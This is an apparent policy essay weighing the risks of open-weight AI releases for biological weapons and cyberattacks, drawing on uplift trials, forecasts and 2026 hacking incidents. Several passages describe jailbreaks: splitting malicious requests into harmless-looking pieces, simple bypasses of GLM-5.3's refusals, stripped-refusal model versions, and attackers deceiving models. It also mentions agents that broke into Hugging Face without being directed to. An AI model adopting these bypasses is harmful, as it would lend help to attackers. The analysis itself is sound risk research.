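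The agreement gives Moonshot some control over the bigger hosts. The threshold is $20 million in yearly revenue, which the blog Interconnected calls "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot could in principle require those companies to monitor their customers as a condition of the deal, but that would not cover private copies.

Stricter licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. To enforce a licence, a developer has to find out about the breach, identify who did it and sue them somewhere that a court will act. Even finding out is difficult when the model is running on a private computer.

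### Why the loss grows with time

A developer tests its model before release with the tools and training methods available at the time, but people go on using the weights for years. They can connect the model to better software, train it on new material or combine it with other models. Casper and colleagues warn that users can add harmful abilities as well as remove safeguards.

The software around a model matters a good deal for cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that had set up AI agents to carry out most steps of a break-in. By September 2026, Anthropic was seeing every kind of attacker it investigated work this way, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of the setup. A model released before that software existed can use it too, even though the developer's safety tests could not have included it.

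Further training can add even more, as the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed. Z.ai's result is probably close to the most outsiders could have done with the same base model in two months. Solid measurements of how much outsiders add are hard to find.

Closed models also get better with new tools, but their developer can test them again, tighten the filters or retire them, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4. An open model's developer can run the same tests and publish the results, but it can't tighten the filters on copies other people are running or retire those copies.

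Capability gains after release matter less once a stronger open model comes out and most attackers switch to it. They are most worrying for a model that stays the best available for a long time or is unusually good at something dangerous. A security flaw that a model could exploit in 2026 may also be gone from most systems by 2028.

### Closed safeguards fail too

Defenders of open release can reasonably reply that the comparison so far overstates the safety of closed models, whose safeguards can be bypassed. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around those safeguards. It also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

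Anthropic's investigations found many simpler failures. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group building spyware, but refused less often when the group split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. Criminals used a stolen customer key to run Claude for about three weeks. In another biology case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, for a customer of a covert reseller. The classifiers did not block it because the work focused on weakening the virus.

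Releasing a model's weights adds less risk if attackers can already get dangerous help from closed models. How much less depends on how quickly developers fix jailbreaks. Suppose somebody finds a serious jailbreak for a closed model every three months, and the developer takes ten days to fix each one. An attacker who hears about every jailbreak immediately has the model's full abilities for about 40 days a year, compared with 365 for downloaded weights. If each fix took two months, the attacker would have about 240 days with the closed model, and keeping it closed would achieve much less.

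These numbers are invented, and they leave out some advantages of the closed model. The attacker has to send every request through the developer's servers, where staff may notice it. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help with this. A jailbreak may also unlock only one narrow ability, as with the technique that Amazon's researchers found. But Anthropic can't count the jailbreaks it never discovers, and it also has a commercial interest here. There is better evidence that it fixes jailbreaks than that it finds most of them.

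Stolen weights are a harder case, because the developer permanently loses control of the stolen copy and can't update it. A thief with a copy of Mythos 5.2 could remove its remaining safeguards and run it privately, just like someone who had downloaded an open model. Still, a government that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it to itself, whereas a public release would give it to everyone at once. The risk of theft is a reason to guard the weights better, and it would justify publishing them only if theft were nearly certain and the thieves were likely to share them.

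## Help with biological weapons

Losing control of a model could kill the most people through biological weapons, because a contagious disease, unlike a bomb, keeps spreading without further effort from the attacker. If each infected person infects two others, the tenth round of infection produces about a thousand new cases for every original one. An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average.

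Few people both want to start a pandemic and have the skill to do it. The concern is that AI will make the skill more common. Textbooks and papers already describe many laboratory methods, but they don't explain why a particular experiment failed, as a supervisor might. A capable model can try to do this for anyone who asks. In the formula for marginal risk, this would raise p, each attacker's chance of success. It might also raise N, the number of attackers, because people may try something that used to look hopeless.

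In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). It is much less clear how much this ability helps an untrained person in a laboratory.

### What open models will answer

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of whether models can tell dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts. Of these, 249 ask for information that SecureBio thinks a model should give nobody. Another 149 concern research with both good and harmful uses, and SecureBio would reserve answers to these for vetted scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some are borderline.

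SecureBio tested 52 models on the prompts. The most cautious closed models refused almost all of the dangerous ones, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and none answered fewer than 75%. The strictest models refused a few more harmless prompts, mostly ones closely related to a dangerous topic.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are similar. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Well-known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

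The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks (work that could be used for medicine or for a weapon) in a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. This looks worse than CAISI's result, probably because the two groups asked for different things. A model may refuse a question that sounds harmful and still help with ordinary-looking laboratory work that has a harmful use.

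All three groups tested open models with their refusals still in place. The results show what a careless or impulsive user would encounter, but they understate the help available to someone who removes the refusals. The tests also do not measure the quality of the answers, which matters because a confident wrong answer could delay an attacker by weeks. CAISI scored whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check that the detail was correct, and SecureBio has not yet added answer quality to its scoring.

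Open models did well where testers measured their ability. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks, and OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found gpt-oss about level with o3. But these tests involved only the models, not people trying to use their advice.

### Whether the help works in a laboratory

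Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, all done at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

On four of the sets, experts had answered the same kind of question with the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so time may explain part of the difference. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were apparently not getting the most out of the models and might improve with practice. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information.

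*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

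Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

Only nine people finished all three tasks. Four had AI (5.2% of their group) and five did not (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and did so about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. They struggled with assembling DNA, for which the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

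Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is that AI helped modestly. It may not have helped at all, but a tenfold improvement would be very hard to reconcile with these data.

The trial used closed models, but the companies' safety classifiers were off, so participants were in roughly the same position as someone running downloaded weights. The models date from mid-2025, however, and CAISI has since found GLM-5.2 comparable in general ability to a closed model released nearly four months after the trial ended. The public can therefore now download a stronger model than most of the participants had.

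The trial may understate the danger because two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and later tools may be easier for a beginner to use. The low completion rate also left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial may also overstate the danger, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain everything and join the steps together. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

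The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have training. One of its authors, writing for METR, notes that it tested only whether AI could help novices do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Studying teams of experts who want to create something new would be much harder. Yet a trained biologist may gain more from a model than a novice would, because they know what to ask and can spot a bad answer.

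Setting up the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and AI companies released four new frontier models during the trial. The METR author therefore suggests running such trials perhaps twice a year, with quicker tests for each release, but concedes that this plan would not work for releases that nobody can roll back.

### An estimate of the deaths

In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause perhaps 100,000 more expected deaths a year than keeping such models closed behind good safeguards. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, so most years would bring few or no deaths and a rare year would bring millions. Anthropic had recently released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model could give such help.

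Most of the figure comes from the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt guesses that open models of this kind would add "somewhat more than 0.1%" to the yearly chance of one:

expected deaths a year = added yearly chance × deaths in the pandemic

An added 0.1% annual chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people on average gives 0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year, less than a third of Greenblatt's total of 100,000. Reaching that total would take an added chance of about 0.33%, or one extra pandemic every 300 years, which Greenblatt's "somewhat more" than 0.1% may cover. At 0.1%, the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. Greenblatt also stresses that a few possible pandemics would be far worse than the rest, and that one well-publicised attack might inspire others.

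The table shows how far the answer moves with the two inputs.

| Added yearly chance | 3 million deaths | 30 million deaths | 100 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 300 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.33% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 330,000 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |

There have been no recorded AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate the added chance of one, so estimating it takes judgement. One objection is that terrorists who want to do as much damage as possible already have cheap ways to do so and rarely use them. Greenblatt accepts that the small number of potential bioterrorists cuts the risk substantially, but thinks a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to account for probabilities this low.

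In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but o3 had already done it by April 2025.

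That is an increase of 1.2 percentage points, well above Greenblatt's, but for a much smaller disaster. The extra risk would amount to 1,200 expected deaths a year if every such epidemic killed just 100,000 people, and 360,000 if every one were as bad as COVID. The forecast also covers the effect of AI in general, and closed models might account for most of that effect.

The same experts gave a median forecast of 1.25% for a more extreme case, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The forecast fell to 0.4% if frontier models had to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and major economies required companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove most of the extra risk, but they forecast the effect of all the measures together, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from keeping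 weights closed.

Later forecasts were lower. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish the three core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were less accurate than people with good general forecasting records. When 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That estimate covers accidental leaks as well as attacks.

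The forecasters put the chance at 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. Experts underrated AI on written tests and overrated its help in the laboratory, which is a reason to distrust any single row of the table. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 also assumes that models help amateurs a great deal, which the trial did not show for the models of mid-2025. The estimate seems too high for those models but could be about right for a much more capable one.

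Greenblatt puts the damage in money at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open release are that large. (Greenblatt nevertheless thinks release may do more good than harm overall, because of its possible effect on the risk of an AI takeover.)

### Fast attack and slow defence

In July 2026, dozens of technology companies signed a letter arguing that open weights help defenders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a reply disputing this for biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID vaccines into use, as an example.

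An attacker needs one working agent and one release, while defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the pathogen, design a vaccine, test it, make billions of doses and persuade people to take them. AI can probably shorten the design stage considerably. It will have more trouble speeding up clinical trials, in which researchers must wait to see who falls ill, or the construction of factories. Giving both sides the same model therefore helps attackers more if they lack knowledge and defenders lack factories and time.

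This also makes the lag between closed and open models less useful to defenders. A few months might be enough to patch a browser, but it is far too little time to vaccinate a country against a disease that does not exist yet. Governments can prepare without knowing which germ will be used, for example by improving the ventilation of buildings and storing protective masks. Those measures would narrow the attacker's advantage, but they also take years, so they would have to start well before a dangerous release.

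Amodei calls the imbalance between attack and defence a worry and wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, in every country including China, to settle it. Testing can show how much a model helps an attacker but is less useful for estimating how long the defence would take, and Amodei's argument relies on both. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question, although Amodei says the company has never sought a ban on open models.

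### Whether small disasters would come first

Scott Alexander agrees that bioterrorism is frightening but doubts that it justifies a preemptive ban. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that most bioterrorists are very bad at it. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of non-government bioterror attacks killed no one, and the list leaves out people whom the police caught before they released anything. Classic agents such as anthrax and ricin do not spread from person to person in a way that could cause a pandemic.

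Alexander expects AI to make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first sign would be something like an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. Governments that ignore distant threats tend to overreact to recent ones, so he expects them to panic and ban everything at that point, long before anyone could wipe out a town. Campaigning for a ban now would use up political goodwill and probably fail.

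Alexander concedes a strong counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. As a rough illustration, if an average year has two attempts at random times and the interval lasts six months, one attempt is expected and the chance of none is e⁻¹, or about 37%. If the interval lasted two years, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, would be about 2%.

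Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. With four attempts a year instead of two, the chance of no warning in six months falls to about 14%. Alexander also expects AI-assisted hacking to alarm governments before any biological attack does. That seems quite likely, though the alarm might lead to rules that cover hacking but not biology.

The argument has two further weaknesses that apply particularly to open weights. First, governments have to learn that an attacker used AI, which is harder when the model ran on a private computer. Second, a ban on new releases can't recall models that are already published. If the warning comes from a model that doubles an attacker's chances, banning stronger models would still prevent most of the harm. But the ban comes too late if developers have already published a much stronger model, or if further training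 can turn the published model into one.

Contagion also makes it less certain that attacks would worsen gradually. Deaths from anthrax rise roughly in proportion to the attacker's effort, but with a contagious disease, a small improvement can turn an outbreak that would fade after a few cases into one that keeps growing. Early failures might go unnoticed, and the first visible success could be a pandemic. Still, Alexander is right that a first AI-assisted attack would more likely resemble the clumsy attacks of the past than a perfect one.

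### Screening orders for DNA

Some defences work whether an attacker gets advice from Claude, a copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, or a book. For example, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Greenblatt supports much stricter screening, along with filtering virology out of the training data of open models.

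Screening is less effective if some companies do not do it, because an attacker can look for one of them. This is presumably why Williams and colleagues asked the experts about making screening a legal requirement across major economies. Screening does little against a government, which can make its own DNA. Hong and colleagues did not test screening in their laboratory trial, because they gave participants the DNA fragments they needed.

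## Help with cyberattacks

Forecasts about AI-assisted hacking are easier to check than forecasts of an AI-assisted pandemic, because nobody has recorded such a pandemic. Several people publicly made hacking forecasts in April 2026, and open-weight models have since come close to the level of ability that alarmed them.

An exploit is a working attack built on a particular software flaw, and a patch is an update that removes the flaw. Building an exploit is usually harder than finding the flaw, so testers measure the two skills separately.

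### What people predicted in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find serious flaws and build exploits for them with little human help. The company kept the model from the public and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing so they could start fixing flaws first.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects what people said that week. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the effect on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Mowshowitz thought Mythos would give attackers previously unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software, and wrote that "it would be chaos".

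On 9 April, Lambert (2026) complained in *Interconnects* of "open-weight fearmongering" and argued that critics were basing a broad policy on too many unknowns, and that restricting open models could leave defenders less prepared.

Anthropic's claim that the abilities would soon spread is easy to test. Wiblin and Mowshowitz described what would happen if attackers had Mythos itself, but Anthropic did not release the weights. The nearest substitute for attackers is an open model of similar ability, which would arrive later, after defenders had had more time to prepare.

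Some people thought that point had come by June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026) argued that open models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot.

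### What Kimi K3 could do

The British and American testing institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The assessment was small because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what they could run.

The institutes first tested K3 on ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent Chrome flaws. A model earns partial credit for each stage it reaches, and the last stage is a full exploit, in which it runs arbitrary code on the target. The institutes then ran K3 ten times on "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI had earlier used to test GLM-5.2.

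The table shows the results. The average for the best closed models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the network (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs. Four publicly available closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven of ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if instructed to and given initial access.

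A real network would probably be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure it could be completed. But an attacker doesn't need to succeed every time. If K3 has a 10% chance against each of many equally weak networks, the chance of at least one success after n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 65% after ten attempts and 90% after twenty-two.

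K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but those safeguards were on for ordinary customers. So in late July, a criminal could choose between a stronger American model that often blocked hacking requests and K3, which was weaker but rarely blocked them. For someone who already had GLM-5.2, K3 was a modest improvement.

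The Decoder suggests a reason for K3's weakness. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have taught K3 a lot about programming and little about exploits. This depends on an accusation, and Moonshot may simply have cared less about hacking. (It later left cybersecurity data out of the training of K3.1 Pro altogether.)

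### GLM-5.3

K3 was the strongest open model for hacking for only about a month. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was as good as the best closed models at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in source code, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that in a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while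 Mythos 5 finished 181 and 247. GLM-5.3 gained much less from the extra four hours, so it was probably running out of tasks it could do.

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, where Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in public hands. Their main evidence was that GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview in turning Chrome flaws into full exploits. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored nothing.

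Mythos Preview, which GLM-5.3 tied with, dates from April. In the July assessment, the best closed models produced full exploits for about half the flaws, compared with about one attempt in eight for GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's test. The two set-ups may differ, but the comparison fits the lag of about four months that CAISI estimated. The gap was also large in Irregular's tests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

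Even so, GLM-5.3 could do things no earlier open model had managed. In one Anthropic session, it worked for a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention and found several previously unknown flaws in a browser. It combined them into an exploit that let a malicious web page read any file on a visitor's computer. According to Kumari, the researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers, and they reported the browser flaws to the browser's maintainers.

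GLM-5.3 refused Anthropic's direct request for help with an attack, but simple ways around its safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Several developers released versions of GLM-5.3 with weakened refusals within days of the launch, so the two-week delay gave defenders a little more warning but no lasting protection. An altered GLM-5.3 still needs enormous computing power to run at a useful speed, according to Tom's Hardware, but a criminal group could rent that power.

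### The patch gap

Epoch AI tried GLM-5.3 in the autumn. In a passage Lambert quotes, Epoch describes using the model to make a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page, and that finding the exploit is only one of several steps.

Epoch presented the work as a study of the patch gap, the time when attackers can learn about a flaw but users don't yet have the fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study from June, looked at 18 Firefox security patches. The median wait for a release containing the fix was 19 days. That is fast, as companies often take weeks or months to fix the software they run.

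Suppose an attacker used to need 30 days to turn news of a patch into an exploit, and a model cuts this to one day. Firefox users, who get the patch after 19 days, used to be safe and are now exposed for 18 days. A company that takes 90 days to patch was already exposed for 60 days and is now exposed for 89. People therefore lose most of the protection they gained by patching quickly.

Maintainers also may not be able to patch flaws as fast as models find them. Alongside GLM-5.3, Z.ai opened a public register of flaws that it and its partners had found, with 2,436 entries across 269 open-source projects. On 18 August, noze counted 53 that Z.ai had disclosed and 2,383 that it was still keeping private. Flaws are normally kept private for a while to give maintainers time to fix them. Several security firms and universities contributed to the register, so the model did not find every flaw. But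 somebody still has to check and fix each one, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

### October 2026

So many serious security problems became public between 16 and 23 October that people in the industry called the period Black October. The best known were two flaws in PHP that an attacker could use to take over a web server. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of the websites whose language researchers can identify.

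Researchers had suspected this kind of weakness for about twenty years but had never made an attack work. The security firm Calif did so in early August, using OpenAI's models and its own experts. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that the Google-owned firm Wiz found the flaws separately with in-house models. According to Mowshowitz's *The Hackening* (2026), Dan Lorenc, who helped test the fixes, found the same problem in one evening with a frontier model. No one has reported that an open-weight model contributed to the discovery.

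Details leaked hours before the fix was ready on 21 October. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, counted tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and millions later. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, citing WIRED and The Guardian, reports that the UK took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution.

Successful attacks were much rarer. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* followed up the main problems after the month ended.

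| Problem | Fixed | What attackers did with it |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | Widespread attempts; one campaign took over 24 firewalls |
| Brotli, a compression tool | 21 October | US cybersecurity agency lists it as exploited; few details |
| Plex, a home media server | Early August | Confirmed attacks, including hidden cryptocurrency mining |
| GitLab, a platform for programmers | 21 October | No public reports of attacks |
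| GitLab, an earlier flaw | 12 October | Attempted attacks, including on the Alpine Linux project |
| eMudhra, keys that vouch for websites | Blocked 17 October | No confirmed misuse |

In one example of the patch gap, Plex fixed flaws in its software in early August, but attackers were still using them in October against people who had not updated.

Hacktron also tested how well models could adapt the PHP attack, which needs separate work for each target. Frontier models adapted it in hours, but the open models Hacktron tried could not. That suggests open models contributed little to the PHP attacks. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Hacktron expects the gap to narrow and the 24 firewalls show that somebody could adapt the attack. Investigators found signs of AI tools on that attacker's machines but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

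AI played a clearer part in other attacks that month. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* describes a Reuters report on a criminal whose AI agents broke into more than 100 companies, and a Microsoft warning about an AI tool that hackers had used against hundreds of organisations. The newsletter doesn't name an open model in either case. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026), citing The Information, reports that hackers also attacked 400 financial institutions in Latin America with help from models made by Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI. It adds that the hackers got past some of the safeguards by deceiving the models.

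The Latin American case is the best public evidence that criminals used a model from an open-weight developer that month, though they may have used Moonshot's own service instead of a private copy. They also got help from Anthropic's closed models, so it is hard to say what Moonshot's model added. But investigators usually can't see which model an attacker ran on a private computer, so open models may have played a larger part than the reports show.

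### Was the world "more or less fine"?

A few weeks before the October disclosures, Lambert wrote that an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have left the world "more or less fine", with more attacks but not a new order of risk. As evidence, Lambert cited GLM-5.3, which had reached the same threshold, and said little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert wrote that critics of open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm and were on course to be wrong.

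On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the earlier claim but admitted to being nervous about it and to not being a cybersecurity expert. Lambert wrote that "fine" might suit readers who already expected a hard few years, but that it understated the trouble to everyone else, and that software companies would have to change how they work at considerable expense. Lambert also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described a period of instability, and called Mowshowitz's April warning more reasonable than the others. Lambert added that the chaos had so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products, though that could change.

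Forecasts differ depending on whether they concern more incidents or a collapse. Incidents have increased. Mother Jones reports that Epoch AI's count of critical flaws reported by big technology companies and open-source projects has risen from a couple of dozen a month a few years ago to about 600 in a typical month now. Google's threat researchers say the monthly number of publicly disclosed flaws of all kinds has doubled this year. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) rightly notes that more known flaws don't mean a proportional increase in successful attacks. But there are also plenty of break-ins, and the head of one Japanese security company compared the attacks on Japan to "carpet bombing".

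This increase supports Anthropic's warning that the abilities would spread, since GLM-5.3's weights came out within five months of that warning. It does little to show whether Lambert or Mowshowitz is right, because both expected more attacks.

The October reports describe stolen money, stolen data, precautionary shutdowns and overworked security staff, but no country losing power, payments or internet access for long. That counts against Wiblin's word "disaster", at least as a description of what a model like GLM-5.3 would do in its first few months.

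The calm after Z.ai published GLM-5.3 may be partly the result of keeping Mythos Preview closed, which would make it a poor argument that releasing Mythos in April would have been safe. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders with access to Mythos had spent months looking for flaws and had found more than 10,000 in critical software. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had the same ability before defenders had done any of that work. Criminals may also need longer than three months to build a new model into their operations, and many break-ins are only discovered later.

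Scott Alexander takes a middle position in Astral Codex Ten. He expected criminals with open models to do billions of dollars of damage, and governments to panic and ban open weights long before the internet stopped working. Damage on that scale is already plausible. At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because hackers had apparently stolen billions, although Lambert cautions that thieves were robbing cryptocurrency firms long before AI could help them.

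Mowshowitz reports that many people at a small conference in October expected the internet to become severely hostile within six to twelve months, and some feared that people would have to assume a hacker controlled any connected phone. But Jake Williams, of the security firm Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that although more long-lived flaws would surface, "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". If Williams is right, October was part of a one-off clean-up and the number of newly found flaws will eventually fall.

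### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had not intended the attack. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because analyzing an attack looks much like preparing one. The staff used open-weight models instead, including GLM-5.2, and eventually fended off the attack.

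In *When guardrails go wrong* (2026), Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, called this a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further, saying the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that Papadatos, of SaferAI, considers this overstated.

Ng is right that a classifier does harm when it blocks defenders during a break-in, since they can't wait days for an exemption. Such attacks may become common. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* said that Anthropic, Meta, Irregular and AISI had all had similar incidents in the past year or so.

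The case is a weaker argument for releasing the weights of a frontier model. AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, and it was good enough for the investigation. Hugging Face needed a model that would answer its requests, and it would have got the same help from Claude if Anthropic had already approved the company for defensive work. Vetted programmes can give large companies this access, but a small firm may not know it needs approval until someone has broken in.

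### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The companies that signed the July letter in favour of open weights argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that openness makes models more transparent. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, replied that such arguments come from open-source software, which is safer when many people read the code, and mostly don't apply to weights. This seems right about transparency, because nobody can spot a flaw by reading billions of numbers, as a programmer might by reading code. It is a weaker answer to the first argument, because an open model can find flaws in other people's software whether or not anyone understands how it does so.

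Defenders have advantages in cybersecurity that they lack against a disease. They can test their own systems before anyone attacks, and one good patch can protect millions of users within weeks. Lambert believes open models provide balance, which is true at least for defenders who can't get a closed model, such as the foreign customers Anthropic cut off in June.

But most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that fixing flaws is the bottleneck. In mid-October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to produce 948 working Linux exploits for about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,279 each, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Organisers of a well-known hacking contest have paid $20,000 for a single such exploit. A maintainer still has to write and check a fix for each of OpenAI's exploits, and then millions of people have to install it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the process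 that produced the PHP fix too slow and manual for what is coming, and suggested that governments might have to repair other people's servers.

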